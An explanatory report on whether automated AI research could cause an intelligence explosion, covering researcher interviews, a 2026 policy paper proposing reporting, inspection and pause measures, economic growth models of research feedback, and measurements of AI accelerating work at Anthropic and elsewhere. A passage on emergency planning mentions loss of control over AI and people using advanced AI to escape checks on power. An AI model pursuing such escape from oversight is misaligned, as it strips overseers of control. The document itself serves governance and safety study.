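Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one researcher at an AI company thought the change would be gradual.

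The forum question of recursive improvement became a normal topic at some frontier companies before it was respectable in many universities. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed it and that managers encouraged this. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

One explanation is that company researchers see new models first and have watched earlier objections fail. Another is that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies also need to impress investors. Academics have reasons for doubt too, since peer review rewards criticism and the field's promises have often failed. The interviews can't separate these explanations. They covered only seven current company researchers and nine academics, so a few different volunteers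 could have changed the comparison.

How Field and colleagues found participants matters even more. They searched for people who had written about recursive self-improvement, recruited at related workshops and asked participants to recommend others, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had never thought about the subject. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. The 20 out of 25 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all AI researchers who are worried.

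The study's summary also differs from its detailed results in two places. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal or government use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. The summary reports that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, while the detailed results count five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. The first author developed the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers used to compare groups, so differences of one or two people mean very little.

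The interviews are more useful for the tests that participants proposed. A nonprofit researcher said that an AI training a seven-billion-parameter model by itself would be a meaningful sign, even if it didn't always succeed. PostTrainBench comes fairly close, though its agents adapt existing models of up to four billion parameters rather than training them from scratch. A PhD student wanted an AI to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a much larger model, a test that no PostTrainBench result meets.

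### The joint paper of September 2026

In late September 2026, 22 authors published the paper that *TrainExplorer* had cited. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model had come out of the earlier debate, was also an author, but Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom were not. Another author, Jeff Clune, had worked on the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

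Chan and colleagues argue that automated AI research might soon cause an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare for one now. They use estimates of the returns to research effort that would allow progress to accelerate, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that Chan and colleagues say self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, but correctly added further down that they consider it far from certain.

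Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Much of the evidence is private, because companies use their new models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report:

- what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient;
- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
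- how far computing power, data, long training runs and tasks that AI can't do are slowing progress;
- who decides when AI may do more of the research, how people supervise it, and what incidents have occurred.

They also suggest that independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside some companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or passes some agreed level.

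Reporting would not slow research down, so Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to control its pace. A government might require adequate safety measures before a company could expand automated research, or limit how much capabilities could increase in a given period. It could also prepare to pause particular research in data centres. The researchers propose that countries share information about incidents, agree on verifiable limits, and run war games. They acknowledge that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to hold back every company except its favourite.

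The remaining proposals assume that an explosion happens anyway. Governments would need faster ways to make decisions and emergency plans for mass unemployment, conflict or loss of control over AI. Courts, legislatures and the public would need protection against an official or company that used advanced AI to escape the usual checks on power. Chan and colleagues think such safeguards can take years to establish, so waiting for proof would leave too little time.

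Christiano had expected people to see a gradual acceleration before anything more dramatic, and these proposals depend on something similar, because reporting and inspection are useful only if there is time to act on the results. If an intelligence explosion took only days, as Yudkowsky had thought possible, a quarterly report would arrive too late, though limits already in force might still help.

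Pachocki and Clark signed a paper that proposes inspectors for companies like their own. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the concern as an outsider's misunderstanding. But both men work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, and large companies might find strict rules easier to meet than new competitors would. None of the paper's authors lists an affiliation with Google or Meta.

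Another problem is deciding when the stronger measures should begin. Chan and colleagues want plans that governments can activate as evidence comes in, but concede that nobody has worked out a precise way to identify an intelligence explosion. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues had explained the difficulty: the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. Governments could start collecting the figures without settling this, but they would need an answer before ordering a company to slow down.

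## Whether automated research would speed itself up

A better AI can do more research, but the next improvement is also harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. The positions in this debate differ most sharply on whether that would happen. Yudkowsky expected reinvested intelligence to bring large returns, while Chollet and Thorstad expected the returns to shrink. Chan and colleagues based their warning partly on estimates that fully automated AI research would keep getting faster. Other economists have used similar equations and found the feedback too weak for that, at least for now.

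### Ideas that get harder to find

The best evidence on whether research gets harder as a field advances comes from human research. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared the rate of progress in various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, it took more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress. Thorstad used one of their results against Bostrom, the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double chip capacity. *Lossy self-improvement* cites the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who expected a similar "complexity brake" in the study of intelligence.

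But the growing difficulty of designing chips doesn't rule out acceleration. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold rise in research is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of research went with about five doublings of capacity. If computers had been able to do all of the design work, and the amount they did had risen in line with their capacity, the supply of design work would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the next chip, although the time needed to build factories would still have slowed progress.

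### The growth model

Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The other two symbols represent opposing views of research:

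- λ is how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. This happened in Chollet's simulation, where later researchers found less than earlier ones.

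If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour L rises in proportion to software efficiency A, as in Ord's formula L = C × A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β). Economists compare λ and β using the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays at the same percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ = β but can otherwise differ from λ/β.

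Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would then grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

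Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long the doublings take if β = 1 and the first takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress continues but slows. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the infinite series of doublings is complete after about 3.4 times the length of the first, or 41 months. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite at that point. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Those who use such equations usually expect them to fit for a while and then fail when progress reaches some limit.

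The value of r determines whether growth accelerates but not how sharply. If β = 1, an r of 1.5 means λ is also 1.5, so extra researchers would make one another more productive. In Ord's version of the model, λ is at most 1. If λ = 1, an r of 1.5 means β is about 0.67. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the series converges after 58 months instead of 41.

Ord also points out that A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. The model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, and he suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He regards this result as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its AI researchers to make their successors more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if AI can already do all the research as well as people can, which the model assumes.

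### What r might be

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to include such feedback in a formal forecast. It allowed for AI to contribute to AI research somewhat earlier than to the rest of the economy. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The AI explosion might never happen*, one reader called it the best of about half a dozen models and thought such models showed that an explosion would happen. Another had read much of Davidson's report and still expected less from recursive self-improvement.

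In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth considered the software loop alone, assuming an AI that could handle the whole process from choosing research questions to testing new systems. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which means an r above 1, so automated research would accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), cite the same study as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate without additional feedback. The two conclusions are compatible because ideas can get harder to find, slowing a fixed team, while a team that grows with every improvement still speeds up.

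Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The simple model gives a similar answer. If β = 1, r = 1.5 and software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, the pace of improvement increases tenfold after about 1.6 years. By then software is 100 times as efficient as at the start. Human researchers would need about four years for the same gain at a steady tripling every year, so the amount of improvement isn't far-fetched. The doubtful assumption is that r would stay the same while AI systems replaced the people whose work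 produced the historical data.

The data are also poor. If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows the value of r each would imply if research input tripled every year, roughly as they assume. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

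| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole process, from a newer study | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These values imply anything from a loop that quickly fades to one that accelerates strongly. Research input is uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year, while the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 1 if research input also tripled each year, but 1.6 if it only doubled. Ho and Whitfill attribute the experts' wide disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, so they called for experiments.

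### The time one loop takes

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as though every tiny improvement immediately helped to find the next. In practice, researchers have to develop an improvement, train or modify a system, and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord shows that accounting for these steps greatly changes what the model can predict.

If there is a shortest possible time for one trip round the loop, only a limited number of trips can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains. For growth to become infinite in finite time, two conditions must hold:

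1. The times for successive loops must add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from successive loops must add up to more than any limit.

If successive loops take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, they meet the first condition because their times add up to two years. Growth then becomes infinite within those two years even if each loop adds only the same small amount. Loop times of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, don't meet the condition because their sum eventually exceeds any limit, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however fast the gains grow. Yudkowsky's 1998 example of computers designing faster computers met both conditions.

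Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times could shrink towards zero. A replacement for today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades to develop, and better pretraining takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same. Weco's scaffold-rewriting experiments fit this expectation, since they all ended with nearly the same grade. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more. Developers might get around this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method could go.

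A minimum loop time still allows very fast progress. Suppose each loop doubles efficiency and takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months. Without a minimum, efficiency would become infinite after 24 months. If no loop can take less than a month, efficiency would be 32 times its starting level by then, and would keep doubling every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase each year. With a minimum of three months, it would grow sixteenfold a year, compared with perhaps threefold today.

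Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Growth would begin at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens the loop. It would then settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as improvements run out.

This also makes an explosion hard to identify while it is happening. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, though it might look as if it will. An r above 1 over some period is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show what r will be later. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their loops take, especially for pretraining and for later training with answers that a computer can check.

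### Whether researchers would run out of chips

A more immediate objection is that research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips might produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

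How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on whether labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more labour can make up for the shortage. Researchers might study old results more carefully, predict which experiments will fail, or write code that runs faster. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other, just as extra bus drivers are of little use without more buses.

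Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. With equal weights for labour L and experiment compute E, research output is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs start at 1. Suppose labour increases tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and output is (½√10 + ½)², or 4.3 times as high. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output is 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½), or only 1.8 times as high. Further increases in labour make the difference much larger:

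| Labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

If σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise output above 2, and a software-driven explosion would soon stall. The middle case, where the formula becomes √(L × E), could also prevent an explosion, because doubling labour raises research output by only 41%. This halves the effective value of r, so an r of 1.5 becomes 0.75 and progress slows down.

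Limited computing power may be less of a constraint on automated research if better software reduces the amount each experiment needs. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, so the effective computing power for experiments rises along with labour. This doesn't help if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models, because the larger experiments use up the savings.

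In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how these companies responded to changes in the relative prices of computing power and labour. If computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers and a company then uses four times as much of it per researcher, σ is 2. If the company uses only 41% more, σ is 0.5.

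Labour and compute appeared to be substitutes when all research compute was counted equally, but complements when the count was adjusted for the growing size of the leading models. For example, if a laboratory has 100 times as much computing power as before, the first method counts that as 100 times the capacity for experiments. But if the leading models also take 100 times as much compute to train, the laboratory can run no more full-size experiments than before.

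The dispute therefore depends partly on whether small experiments are good enough. Results from small experiments can be misleading, as with the five-minute training runs in Karpathy's autoresearch. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results for larger models from very small ones, and that AI might find better ways to do so. No method, including Whitfill and Wu's, can settle this with data from four companies over ten years when AI did little of the research.

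#### Software that needs larger computers

Compute might also limit the use of discoveries after researchers have made them. Most forecasts assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent software improvements had helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against the assumption.

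They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and software efficiency, A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 unless T also increases. In this case, automated researchers could keep making discoveries without producing a better AI.

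However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their employers kept buying larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that worked well on existing chips. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist, because companies have had so little reason to look for them.

In reality the stock of chips can grow, because a company with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model, where it can help sustain acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But this loop is slower, and they note that investment might eventually grow too large for the economy to support. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first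 three months of 2026.

### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Thorstad's tenfold limit on speeding up a process that is nine-tenths automated holds only if the remaining tenth is never automated. If AI later takes over nine-tenths of that tenth, the limit rises to a hundredfold, so bottlenecks matter less if automation keeps advancing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three other economists in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

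Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI development than others, which could produce short spurts of growth. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient would make overall training 1.8 times more efficient. Even if that process needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's saving of 1% of Gemini's training time came from kernel optimization, so such gains may not continue for long.

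A shortage of training data might have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text from the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have got round this in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's own attempts. They may be able to do the same in much of AI research, though it would be harder in a field like biology.

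Progress might therefore accelerate in some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become far better at raising benchmark scores without becoming much better at running a hospital. Gains in the narrow abilities might also carry over to the broad ones, for example if an AI found a way to learn new tasks from very few examples. But an acceleration in software efficiency doesn't by itself establish that everything else will speed up.

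### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues combined these relationships into a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The calculation goes like this:

1. Software efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. From the historical effect of training compute, they estimate that this adds about 6.5 points to the index.
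2. They take r to be 1, so research effort also has to rise by a factor of 2.7 to produce the next equal gain in efficiency.
3. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 6.5 points make research effort 2.7 times as large. This comes to about 15% per point on a logarithmic scale, or 17% with ordinary compounding.

They then roughly estimated how much each point actually raises productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start of that period, the gain is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. To reach it, the staff would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive.

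Naam, whose chart of the loop's strength relies on the same model, was more pessimistic and estimated that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI can automate only short parts of the research process and that each increase in its ability should speed research up by less. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. The same essay describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that every unit of AI progress had become more expensive and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

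Much of the difference between 9% and Naam's figure could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The next table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to these estimates and several values of r. A result of 1 means the loop could sustain itself.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.9 |
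|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, low end of METR's survey | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 times, high end of METR's survey | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 4 times, Anthropic staff's estimate | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.07 |

Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1–0.2, close to the lowest figures in the table. The most favourable figures, Anthropic's estimate and the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central values, together put the loop just above the threshold. They are probably too high, so they are not good evidence that the loop has passed it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and making staff more productive helps less than it seems when research also needs computing power. But the conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on very uncertain numbers.

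An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The total gain is still fourfold, but each of the last four points adds about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that newer models probably help more per point than older ones, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think it is probably getting close.

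Other evidence is equally ambiguous. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently found this work worth paying for, but the increase also means research input was growing much faster than before, so r would be lower unless progress sped up as well. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merged per day. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that this rise makes an individual productivity gain of more than twofold plausible. That is far less than eightfold and still compatible with a loop below the threshold.

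A loop below the threshold can still make AI progress much faster while companies keep adding staff and chips. If its strength is 0.56, each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the original. Long-run growth is about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but it would slow down if companies stopped adding staff and chips. *Iron Makes Iron* discusses METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding could fit a loop of this kind, so faster progress is not by itself evidence that the loop can run without more chips and people.

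Critics of the pessimistic view also question whether past returns predict future ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to doing advanced work within a few years. He thinks persistence and a large number of attempts could uncover many easy improvements in AI research. This is plausible for problems with a quick test, but less so for questions that require a month of training on thousands of chips, because AI can't make millions of attempts at those.

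In a separate METR note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the calculation, call their numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, whose author expects rapid progress and considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility, points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when something happens. A modest error in these estimates could therefore move a forecast by years.

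### Testing the model inside a laboratory

Companies could learn much more by experimenting on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

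The answers would need to be very accurate. In the equal-weights model, doubling labour with fixed compute raises output by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and a manager could easily confuse the two. With 100 times the labour, output would be 30 times as high if σ is 2 but less than twice as high if σ is 0.5. A company would learn far more by giving a few teams a very large amount of AI labour than by asking all its managers about a small increase.

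## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

By November 2026, estimates of AI's effect on AI research ranged from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because they measured different things. Companies counted lines of code, or the share of research that an AI directs. Researchers asked employees how productive they felt. METR timed programmers working with and without AI, and later compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025. That comparison comes closest to measuring the rate of progress in the economists' equations, because a company can write far more code without improving its models any faster.

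### Lines of code

The best-known output figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of that year as they had a few years earlier. Merging code means adding a finished change to the company's shared programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. It adds that the company does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

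A language model may write 300 lines where a careful programmer would have written 100. Cheap code also encourages people to start projects that were not worth a week of their time before, such as a tool they will use once. And code is only one ingredient of research. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else:

output = √(code × other work)

If code and other work count equally, producing eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code counts for only a quarter, output is multiplied by 8^¼, or about 1.7.

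Kwa (2026), at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate a more than twofold gain. He assumed that lines of code are as good and concise as they were before 2025. If half of the lines are padding, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and the equal-weights formula gives a gain of exactly 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion, and Claude, rather than a second person, checked the mathematics.

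Anthropic also tests each new model by having it try to speed up some training code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, though, making one piece of code much faster may hardly shorten a whole training run. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody had audited the figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

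### The share of work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The critic Nathan Calvin soon cited the figure in the argument about the company's intentions, alongside Anthropic's spending on computing power to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints his list of objections.

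The index measures who directs the work, not how quickly the work leads to better models. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole process would run 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect could be smaller if Claude mostly leads easy tasks, or larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason to be careful with small changes.

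The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The projection rests on only six months of data. People have probably kept the tasks Claude is worst at, in which case the last quarter of the work will take longer to automate than the first.

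OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. But people had stepped in to help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, so a count of successful tasks includes a good deal of human work.

### Asking the people who do the research

Employees can consider things a line count misses, such as whether the extra code was useful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers estimated AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Both estimates can be right. Someone who now runs nine tests in an afternoon instead of three is three times as fast, but the six extra tests may be the least useful.

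The same people thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR considered the answers broadly consistent with one another but gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview drew more criticism. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, thinking and writing. Its writer considered a gain of that size very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from shortly before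 the Mythos announcement, estimates much smaller speed-ups in research engineering, of about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models had not yet become dangerous through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace the researchers.

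The highest figure came from informal emoji polls on Anthropic's Slack in October 2026. On average, staff said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who has worked with AI every day for two years may no longer have a clear idea of how long a task would take without it.

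### Trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that showed how wrong programmers can be about how much AI speeds them up. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

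The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the staff of an AI company made the same error when they reported a doubling, their real speedup would be about 1.3 times. There is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same size, though. The trial is still useful evidence about self-reports, but it is out of date as a measurement of AI because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026.

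METR therefore collected new data, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists among its work on measuring acceleration. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to recruit people who are willing to work without them.

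The July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which Salvaggio cited, tested more of the research process than programming. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the two unpublished papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have been hard on answers that differed from their own. Unlike a count of merged code, though, the experiment included a judgment of the work's quality. Because the agents worked alone, it did not measure how much they could speed up a good researcher.

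### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Unlike these studies, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured whether a company was producing better models faster. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They had internal test scores, records of training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the staff neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes.

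The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR plotted models that Anthropic never released by the date most employees could start using them.

Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that rate, a year brings nearly as much improvement as the previous two years did. The report contains several other figures, and some accounts of it mix them up:

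| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Main estimate from Anthropic's scores |
| 1.5–2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for the main estimate |
| 1.1–2.9 times | Range of results under other ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.4 times | Result when models from all developers are included |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgment, for which 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

thezvi, for example, labels the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. METR actually wrote that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to either number, which is a judgment with no stated probability. The calculated interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index.

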